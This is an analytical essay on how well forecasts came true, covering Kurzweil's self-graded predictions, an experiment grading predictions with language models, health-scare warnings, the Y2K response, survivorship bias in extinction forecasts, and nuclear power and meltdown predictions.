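In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions about 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct. The 127 include 115 that he marked as entirely correct and 12 that he called "essentially correct". He marked another 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. His tally for the same book earlier that year was 102 out of 108, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

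Kurzweil's claim about the accuracy of his predictions has sometimes changed when repeated. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he said that 86% were correct and 78% "exactly to the year", which is close to his own report. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, quotes him as saying that all 86% were correct to the year.

Other graders arrived at very different figures:

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
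|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 about 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's first volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's follow-up | 105 about 2019 | 12% of marks "true", 52% "false" |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia's list | 7% correct |

Some of the gap between 86% and 7% comes from grading different predictions. Luu used the Wikipedia list because Kurzweil's associate Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86% figure. But the list also includes predictions from other books, and most of its entries are about 2019. Kurzweil did worse on that year. Karnofsky reports that in Armstrong's follow-up, false and weakly false marks outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

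The rest of the gap depends on how a grader reads the text. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 there would be computer displays that project images directly onto the eyes. He marks this correct because such displays existed, including some used by the US Army, and he never said they would be common. Luu marks a similar entry wrong, pointing out that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. Luu's grading is more reasonable, since on Kurzweil's reading people learned almost nothing new from the prediction.

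Kurzweil did write, however, that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used". He defends this prediction by saying that most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices have stacked layers. IEEE Spectrum calls three-dimensional chips a niche product and cites a 2008 market survey that projected they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest even by 2015.

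Other grades depend on dates. Kurzweil predicted translating telephones for 2009 and admits that nobody could buy one as of that June. He considers the prediction fulfilled because, he says, translation apps were among the most popular for several kinds of smartphone by December. Luu, grading a version of the prediction meant for the early 2000s, says the technology was still basically hopeless in 2010. A grader will side with Kurzweil if the product only had to be on sale, but with Luu if strangers had to be able to hold a conversation with it.

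Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains only a small part of his high score. He uses "essentially correct" for predictions he thought were only a few years from coming true, and without these his score drops from 86% to 78%. That is still almost twice what the kinder group of volunteers gave him, so most of the disagreement must be about what his predictions meant and what the world was like in 2009.

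A futurist's score can also depend on how graders treat partly correct predictions. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marks this wrong because the prediction required both to be in wide use, and only neural nets were. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* also thinks Kurzweil was wrong about genetic algorithms, but is impressed anyway because people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. The commenter also thinks Kurzweil was generally much better on software than on hardware and biology.

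Luu does give Kurzweil credit for predicting that cochlear implants would be widely used, although their use had just kept growing slowly. Strict marking can reward a dull prediction over a more insightful one. Some of Kurzweil's defenders say a low hit rate is respectable for someone so bold. Luu answers that this defense works only if some of the hits were bold, and that Kurzweil's were mostly safe, such as his prediction that the global economy would not collapse. But that conclusion depends partly on the marking rule, because giving half credit for the neural network prediction would add a bold one to the hits.

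The volunteers in Armstrong's follow-up marked each of Kurzweil's statements from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and 12% of all their marks were 1s. Luu calls this figure meaningless because volunteers could skip statements, and prefers to average the marks for each statement, after which only 3 of the 105 round to "true". However, 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement, so skipping cannot have distorted the total much. Averaging also pulls marks towards the middle of the scale, which reduces the share of false statements as well as true ones. Only 32 statements, or 30%, then count as plainly false, compared with 52% of the individual marks.

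Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The criticism of his self-assessment is well supported, since no outside grader in the table gives him even 50%. The claim that he was acceptable is harder to defend. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked how to calculate the chance rate, someone conceded in reply that there was "no decent way" to do so.

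Other futurists besides Kurzweil have graded themselves generously. The professional futurist Andy Hines reports in *More on technological forecasting accuracy* that he reviewed forecasts he had helped make in the 1990s about 2025, and judged 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. Luu mentions a futurist who gave himself five out of ten for predictions that most commenters on an internet forum scored at zero. Yegge, by contrast, thought Luu's readers had been too kind to him.

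### Grading by language model

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for many authors would be a lot of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tried to automate part of it, using two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and o1, to find the predictions in a text and score them on Arb's three-level scale. He did not try to automate the difficulty ratings or the collection of texts, which alone had taken Arb five of its eight weeks.

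The test text was an article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star in 1984 about the world of 2019. GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the article on different runs, even with settings meant to keep its output constant. The newer o1 found between 12 and 17.

To validate the method, Spicer compared one typical run with Arb's grades. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found in the article, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. It missed two predictions about fertility, perhaps because they did not seem to concern technology. It also missed predictions of a space station and a return to the Moon, which Spicer suspects it had merged with other predictions about space.

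This validation is weak because it covers one short article with fairly explicit predictions, and Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores, which were generally harsher, closer to Arb's. A fair test would use an article that Spicer had not used to adjust the instructions. The model's training data may also have included other people's verdicts, since blog posts such as *Asimov's Predictions for 2019* (2019) had already assessed the same article. Agreement with Arb also shows only that a model can score predictions as Arb does. If Luu is right that Arb accepted vague remarks as predictions, a model that copied Arb perfectly would accept them too.

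### Sceptics and prophets of doom

Nearly all of these grades are for technology enthusiasts. Luu found that almost everyone on Wikipedia's list saw only the upside of technical progress. The exception was John Zerzan, whom Luu left out because he seemed more a campaigner for social change than a forecaster.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made his predictions easier to check than most sceptics have. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions meant to lower expectations about such things as robots replacing truck drivers and a human settlement on Mars. He promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*. Brooks grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but he committed in advance to reviewing all of them.

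None of these graders has checked a well-known doom writer's predictions one by one. Luu took only a "quick informal look" at some pessimists, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the technology critic Jaron Lanier, and thought them no more accurate than the optimists. In his view, many were too vague to score and the others tended to predict collapses that did not happen, but he gave no hit rate to compare with Kurzweil's 7%.

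Ehrlich's best-known prediction was at least specific. *The Population Bomb*, published in 1968, said that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this did not happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Kurzweil has also moved his dates. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had postponed this to 2029.

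## Health and safety warnings checked against later science

Ehrlich's famine is a single failed prediction, and judging doom predictions as a class requires a list of them. The closest thing to such a list comes from research on health scares. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University compared 31 public warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971 with what scientists knew thirty to fifty years later. The warnings covered subjects such as fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of Mazur's 2004 book of the same name, 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not.

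Mazur took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who chose them because they were controversial. The verdicts on many of them have changed since 1977, so Lawless had much less chance than Navasky to choose cases by their outcome. The list still leaves out warnings that nobody noticed and warnings so plainly right that nobody disputed them.

Mazur counted a warning as valid if it rested on a real threat to health. This test was easier than the one most of the technology forecasts faced, because a warning did not need to include a date. Presumably a warning could also pass if it exaggerated the danger.

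### What marked out the true warnings

Mazur found that warnings were more than twice as likely to be true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution as when it came from a government official or a citizens' group. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Neither the amount of news coverage nor how hard journalists or their sources had worked to publicise a warning made a difference to how likely it was to be true.

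Expertise may be more useful for describing laboratory results than for predicting technology, which could explain the apparent conflict with Wise's finding that knowledge of a field did not help people predict its future. A toxicologist who reports tumours in rats is describing something that has already happened, while an engineer predicting the aircraft of 1940 had to guess what others would invent and buy.

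Mazur found these patterns in the same 31 cases he used to demonstrate them, and a sample that small can produce patterns by chance. One prominent exception is Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about DDT. Both of Mazur's signs would have counted against her. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

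### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) found 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a danger that did not exist, and confirmed four of them. Their paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, drew the cases from a literature search and interviews with experts. Critics of environmental regulation often say that cautious governments make this mistake.

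Two of the three later published the full list in a report for the European Environment Agency. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, define a "regulatory false positive" as a case that meets two conditions. The authorities must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later science must give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they use, which comes from the United Nations' climate panel. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

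| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted on the warning | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at only one of several dangers | Hair dyes and cancer |
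| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case meets the definition | Saccharin |

American regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism turned out not to apply to humans. They also held back food irradiation for years over fears for consumers' health that later reviews did not support. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal blight to return. The blight returned but did far less damage than in 1970, probably because of the weather.

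The fourth case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza strain and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. Several theories seemed to point to an epidemic the next winter. According to one, epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, although that pattern points to 1979. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a link to a rare neurological disease, and the epidemic never came.

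Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible even with hindsight, because so many people could have died. The quality of the forecast depends on how likely the experts thought an epidemic was, which the White House budget office asked at the time. An estimate of 90% would have been badly overconfident, but if they thought the chance was 5%, vaccination might have been a sensible precaution, and one winter without an epidemic would be little evidence against their estimate.

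### What the four confirmed cases leave out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. This has some force as a judgment of regulators, since critics had every reason to put forward their best examples. Yet 28 of those turned out to be real risks, including global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. But finding four false positives among the 88 examples is much weaker evidence of how often people who warn of harm are wrong.

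Hansen and Tickner's definition requires a government to have acted, which is a problem because it excludes some false alarms. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the study's authors later withdrew their support for the finding. In the meantime, many British parents refused the vaccine. This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but Hansen and Tickner classify it as an unregulated alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

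It is also hard to be highly confident that something is harmless. When the paper was written, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The 32 undecided cases, which include mobile phones and genetically modified crops, therefore cannot count against the people who gave the warnings, no matter how long we go without evidence of harm.

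The categories also don't record whether a warning got the size of the danger right. Acid rain is listed as a real risk because it damaged some highly sensitive forests, such as spruce and fir at high elevations in the eastern United States. The same official assessment found that most forests were not known to have suffered. A prediction that forests everywhere would die would fall into the same category as a prediction of the actual damage.

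If all the undecided cases and unregulated alarms turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or 53% of the list. The true figure must be lower, because the unregulated alarms include asbestos in hair dryers, and asbestos is dangerous. Even a perfect count would apply only to cases that critics had nominated, not to warnings in general.

Mazur rejected 42% of the warnings he studied, while Hansen and Tickner found fewer than 5% of their cases to be false positives. The way they selected cases explains most of this apparent contradiction. Mazur started with public controversies and asked whether the danger was real. Hansen and Tickner started with alleged false alarms, then removed those where no government had acted or the science remained unsettled. Mazur counts the cranberry scare of 1959 as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner list it as an open question.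 Their table credits seven cases to Mazur, none of which is among their four false positives.

The two studies disagree about some facts. Hansen and Tickner consider two of those seven, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, to be real risks. But Mazur's figure is more useful for judging predictors, because his list includes true warnings as well as disputed ones and he did not require that a government had acted on them.

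### Missed warnings

Asbestos is the standard example of a missed warning. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and described the sharp, glass-like particles she had seen under a microscope. Britain did not regulate the dust in asbestos factories until the 1930s. It banned the last type in general use in 1999, more than forty years after the link with lung cancer became public.

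The European Environment Agency collected cases of this kind in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. In every case in that first volume, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Hansen and Tickner report that the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

Such a collection can show how institutions ignore evidence, but not how reliable early warnings are, because the editors started with known disasters and looked back for people who had warned of them. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma. If inspectors had reported a hundred dusts as dangerous and only twenty had proved to be, a book about those twenty would still show the inspectors being right every time.

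The same problem weakens Hansen and Tickner's claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. A missed warning qualifies if someone pointed out a real harm and nobody acted. A case counts as a false positive only if the suspected hazard was regulated and there is high confidence that it was safe. Because these rules are so different, the counts cannot show which mistake is more common. They also leave out how much harm each mistake does. Asbestos is a serious case for the sceptics here, since an unnecessary label on saccharin did no comparable harm.

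### Predictions that people act on

A warning can also fail to come true because people act on it. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators did not ban nitrites, because nitrites also prevent botulism, but in 1978 they ordered producers to use less and to add an ingredient that blocks the reaction. Over about twenty years the nitrite left in cured meat fell to a fifth of its former level. Two critics later called the affair one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times, but the safety of bacon made after these changes is poor evidence that the earlier bacon was safe.

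Testing whether a prediction failed because people acted on it requires a comparison with people who ignored it. The year 2000 computer bug allows a rough comparison. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Predictions in the late 1990s ranged from wrong invoices to the collapse of society.

Some of these forecasts were conditional. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American Y2K response, said afterwards that experts had convinced him two years earlier that, without more work, "the world as we knew it would end". Others were unconditional predictions about countries that had done too little to prepare. In September 1999 a United States Senate committee warned that failures abroad could "wash up on our shores" as higher energy prices, shortages and even a mild downturn. It was most worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers, according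 to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and other countries for five weeks around New Year.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that the United States spent about $100 billion on the problem. Worldwide estimates run as high as $500 billion, though nobody kept reliable accounts. Hundreds of failures followed, but none caused serious disruption in any country. The committee said it was somewhat surprised by how little had gone wrong abroad.

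### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Y2K repairs certainly prevented some failures. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a test in which Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The repairs missed some errors. A program at nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women with high-risk pregnancies were told they needed no further testing.

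These examples show that date errors could do real harm, but not that the errors would have spread between systems until whole economies stopped. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that they would not have spread this way, and that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, most of eastern Europe paid little attention, and small businesses and schools in richer countries often did nothing. None suffered the predicted breakdowns. Quiggin concludes that organisations should have repaired their few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they failed.

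Italy did spend money on Y2K, so it is a weaker example of inaction than it seems. Thomas cites estimates of 1999 spending per telephone line, using lines as a rough stand-in for computers. Italy spent $97, about half the American figure of $195, and Venezuela spent $38. Bulgaria came closer to doing nothing. In the index published by the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, Bulgaria spent $2, compared with $318 in Sweden. The Center saw no significant difference in outcomes between countries that started early and those that started late.

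Defenders of the repairs explain this by noting that the cost of correcting a line of code had fallen from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents, because the early starters had paid to develop better tools. The early starters had also learned which devices were safe, so latecomers could skip most of the checking. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign plants, and that many organisations turned their clocks back. Koskinen, in the interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), took the quiet New Year as a sign that the work had succeeded.

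Quiggin replies that if latecomers could catch up so cheaply, other countries should have waited too. That goes a little too far, since someone had to develop the tools first. His stronger reply is that the enormous programme was justified by the need to check vast numbers of individual devices. If the danger had been as widespread as people said, Italy could not have checked its own devices just by borrowing other countries' knowledge.

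The evidence on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and production lines, supports him. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs cannot explain the difference, because the tests measured how many chips had the fault in the first place.

Quiggin also points to the timing of failures. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of them would happen during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. Since he knew of no failure in a critical system that year, he argues that the best estimate of such failures for 2000 was zero. But in surveys before the New Year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had problems with dates, and the public had heard about almost none of them. This shows that the bug was common and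 that companies could usually deal with it quietly.

Banks, hospitals and other users of large, date-dependent systems avoided real trouble by acting on the Y2K warning. But the forecasts of breakdown in unprepared countries were wrong. Repairs in America do not excuse the error, because the forecasts already took account of the repairs known at the time. By its own account, the Cooperation Center did better with its reports from September 1999 onwards, which predicted few serious disruptions or none.

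The main assessments of Y2K also came from people with a stake in the conclusion. Thomas had led the international year 2000 work at the consultancy Deloitte, the Senate committee was assessing a programme it had promoted, and Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat in 1999. In *Y2K*, a blog post written twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin says that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost no serious peer-reviewed research has evaluated the threat or the response.

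He traces much of the overspending to incentives. A manager who proposed waiting would gain little from being right and could be blamed or sued if something broke down, while one who paid for every repair could take credit for a quiet New Year whether or not the repairs had been necessary. People in that position have reason to endorse a doom prediction even if they privately doubt it.

### Extinction and the problem of survivors

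A prediction that a disaster will kill everyone cannot be tested by comparing the outcome with that of an unprepared country. If the prediction came true, nobody would be left to grade it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of human extinction by a certain date, and 10% is exactly right. In nine out of ten such worlds, people survive and give the forecast a Brier score of 0.01. In the tenth, the forecast should score 0.81, but nobody is left to calculate it. A rival who said 0% gets a perfect 0 in the nine surviving worlds and should get 1 in the other. The first forecaster has the better average across all ten worlds, 0.09 against 0.10, but the rival has the better score in every world where someone is alive to calculate it. Forecasters normally get the best expected Brier score by stating their real estimate, but when only survivors can calculate scores, forecasters do best by saying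 0%.

The same difficulty affects attempts to estimate the risk from history, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that humanity survived. Suppose that a technology carries a yearly extinction risk of either 0.1% or 1%. The chance of surviving 75 years is about 93% in the first case and 47% in the second, so survival looks like modest evidence for the lower risk. But if the question is what an observer should expect to see, the answer is survival in both cases, and the clean record is no evidence for either figure.

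Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way. In a well-known objection, John Leslie imagines a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same logic, survival is some evidence of safety. A defender of the stricter view can answer that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have expected to die, whereas people born after a danger has passed were never in that position.

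Even if survival counts as evidence, it rules out only large risks. With a constant extinction risk of 3.7% a year, humanity would have had a 5% chance of surviving the past 80 years. With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 92%, so survival barely helps us distinguish that risk from no risk at all. Smaller accidents and near misses are more informative because people survive to record them.

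The argument applies only to predictions of extinction. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, or a breakdown of Italy's computers in January 2000, and could have reported that the forecasters were right.

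## Nuclear forecasts compared with what happened

Most predictions about nuclear power and nuclear weapons can be checked whether or not they came true, but no one would survive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. Official figures show how much capacity utilities built and how many reactor cores melted, and historians have compared old lists of expected nuclear powers with the countries that later built a bomb.

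### "Too cheap to meter"

The promise of almost free atomic power comes from a 1954 speech to science writers by Lewis Strauss. He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the American agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Strauss said people could expect their children to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. In the same sentence, he predicted an end to great regional famines, nearly effortless travel and much longer lives.

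The historian Thomas Wellock, writing in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found no support in Strauss's papers for the claim that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms. Defenders of the industry have made this claim, arguing that he could not name fusion because the AEC's research on it was secret. The speech dealt throughout with fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers every commercial reactor. A few days later, when radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he stood by the phrase and said the day might be close at hand. When he disclosed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

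Strauss told the reporters that water was already too cheap to meter, so he may have meant a flat charge for electricity rather than free electricity. He had also told the science writers that he was predicting as a private person, since a government body should not indulge in predictions.

The power companies disagreed with him at the time. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the phrase a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The objection was sound, since customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. If fuel accounts for a fifth of the price of electricity, free fuel lowers the price by only a fifth.

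Strauss gave no date for his prediction, but said he hoped to live to see it come true. He died in 1974, and people who were children in 1954 are now over seventy and still have metered electricity. His prediction failed, but it is poor evidence of what the industry believed, and the AEC's official forecasts are a better guide.

### Capacity and demand

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. One large reactor supplies about a gigawatt. The actual figure was 98 gigawatts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, so the forecast was roughly 8 to 15 times too high.

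Utilities were ordering an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, when the AEC made this forecast, according to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, an article by Gielecki and Hewlett for the government's energy statistics agency. But orders had to increase for the forecast to come true. If utilities had ordered 23 one-gigawatt reactors every year from 1965 through 1992, leaving eight years to build the last of them, those orders would have produced only 644 gigawatts by 2000. Instead, utilities cancelled many of their orders and after 1978 placed no new ones for decades.

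Forecasts of total energy use were too high as well. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared several with the actual figure for 2000, which was 103 exajoules. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules.)

| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Exajoules | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute, 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% |
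| Revision by one of its authors, 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Economists Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% |

Many forecasters had simply extended a trend. Energy use had risen in step with national income for decades, and the official forecast assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, Americans learned to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped rising in step with income. Albright attributes the success of early computing forecasts to a visible trend, but energy forecasters had a trend that looked just as reliable. Extrapolation works only while the causes of a trend persist, and forecasters can't identify those causes from a graph of past energy use.

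Wrong price assumptions explain only part of the error. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000 and still overestimated consumption by more than 60%. Models of this kind match actual consumption only if the user enters prices several times higher than the real ones, because the models leave out the inventions and habits that let people do more with less energy.

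Craig and colleagues also conclude that forecasters underestimated their uncertainty. In a government review of dozens of energy forecasts from the 1970s, actual use was at the very bottom of the spread. Someone who treated that spread as the range of possible outcomes would have seen little reason to plan for the actual one. The forecasts varied widely, but many shared an assumption about growth, so nearly all were too high. The AEC's range for nuclear capacity was much too narrow. Its top was less than twice its bottom, even though the AEC was forecasting a young industry 28 years ahead.

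Craig and colleagues describe an optimistic 1962 AEC forecast as designed to sell nuclear plants by arguing that electricity demand would keep growing. A forecaster trying to sell plants has little reason to publish a low estimate or a wide range.

In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that aim for 400 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2050, up from 97 now, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United States*. This is a target, not a forecast, and reaching it would take a net gain of more than 12 gigawatts a year. The association, an industry body, estimates in *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) that world capacity could reach 1,457 gigawatts by 2050, slightly less than the AEC's highest forecast of American capacity alone for the year 2000.

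### What the plants cost

The AEC and the manufacturers expected reactors to become cheaper as companies built more of them. Westinghouse and General Electric sold a number of early plants at fixed prices and, Gielecki and Hewlett report, had to absorb substantial unexpected costs. Later buyers paid for the overruns themselves. According to US Department of Energy figures, 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original construction estimates, excluding inflation and interest. The overruns were larger for plants begun in the mid-1970s than for those begun in the late 1960s, so builders' estimates were not improving.

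Regulators tightened the safety rules during construction, especially after 1979, which explains part of the increase. But overruns continued after that period. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, and NucNet, a nuclear news agency, lists only one other new American reactor since 1996. The Vogtle pair opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. Builders of many other kinds of large project also underestimate time and cost, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy.

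### The critics' forecasts

In the 1970s the physicist Amory Lovins, a prominent critic of nuclear power, proposed a "soft path" on which the United States would use energy more efficiently and get much more of it from renewable sources. His scenario's figure for total American energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, while nearly every mainstream forecast was far too high.

Other parts of the scenario were much less accurate. It showed energy use falling by the end of the century, but use rose by 1.7% a year during the 1990s. It also showed no nuclear power in 2000, when about a hundred reactors were running, and far more energy from renewables than the 7% they supplied. The accurate total may therefore be partly luck. Resources for the Future's 1963 forecast for 1980 was also about right, because energy use grew faster than expected before the oil embargo and more slowly afterwards.

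Lovins was also arguing for what the country could do, and did not present the scenario as the most likely future. He still deserves credit for seeing how much energy could be saved, which mainstream forecasters had missed. The California Energy Commission reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s by studying how people used electricity. Nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning, so the commission correctly expected demand to grow more slowly.

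Experts at the time judged energy forecasts largely by whether they liked the conclusions. In a survey of nearly 200 energy specialists, those who favoured nuclear power gave the quality of Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation and renewables gave it an A−. The views of the nuclear supporters would have been a poor guide to future American energy use.

### How the odds of a meltdown were calculated

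A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown and can melt if it isn't cooled. In the early 1970s no large American commercial reactor had suffered such an accident, so nobody could estimate the risk from past accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to calculate it from the failure rates of reactor parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published his team's report, often called WASH-1400, as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

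The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works or fails. Some branches end in a melted core. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system, such as emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on pumps and valves, so they could calculate the odds of a system failure that nobody had seen.

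If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up all the paths and put the total risk of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The multiplication is valid only if the 1 in 100 already allows for causes, such as an earthquake, that could both burst the pipe and disable the cooling. The sum also omits any path the engineers did not think of. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had included every important path, though it thought a serious omission unlikely.

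The summary was more reassuring than the method justified. It put an individual's risk of death from a hundred reactors at 1 in 5 billion a year, and said an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor doing so in an American population centre. The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way, but put this estimate in notes to the graphs.

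Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the regulators appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to Wellock in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also criticised the summary for using "soothing tones" and ignoring the uncertainty. The regulators disowned the summary.

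Two months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost coolant. Operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse, and much of the core melted. The accident restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. Official inquiries recommended wider use of the study's method, and regulators gradually adopted it.

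The accident supported the team's list of dangers much more than its estimate of how likely a core melt was. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2%.

### Counting the melted cores

We can now test the prediction against much more experience. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts 3,731 American reactor-years to the end of 2011. Just under a hundred reactors have run in most years since, bringing the total to about 5,200. At the predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 0.26, and there has been one, at Three Mile Island. If the prediction was right, the chance of at least one was about 23%, so the American record gives little reason to reject it.

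For the world as a whole, the IAEA (2025), the United Nations' nuclear agency, counted about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024. With 415 reactors in operation, according to the German safety organisation GRS, the total is now about 21,000. The study's rate implies 1.05 core melts. The number observed depends on the rules for counting:

| Accidents counted | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
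|---|---|---|---|
| US: Three Mile Island | 0.26 | 1 | 23% |
| US: also the demonstration reactor at Monroe, Michigan (1966) | 0.26 | 2 | 3% |
| World: Three Mile Island and Fukushima (2011) | 1.05 | 2 | 28% |
| World: also Chernobyl (1986) | 1.05 | 3 | 9% |
| World: also Dumfries, Scotland (1967) | 1.05 | 4 | 2% |

Rasmussen's team studied only large American reactors cooled by ordinary water. That is a good reason to leave out the accidents at Monroe, an experimental reactor cooled by liquid metal; Dumfries, which was cooled by gas; and Chernobyl, a Soviet design. But anyone who leaves out these accidents should also leave out the years that similar reactors ran safely, which would lower the expected number of accidents and make the remaining two somewhat more surprising.

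The team objected to applying its figure to later reactors because it expected them to be safer. The worldwide record therefore counts more heavily against the study, since safer reactors should have had even fewer meltdowns than predicted in the table.

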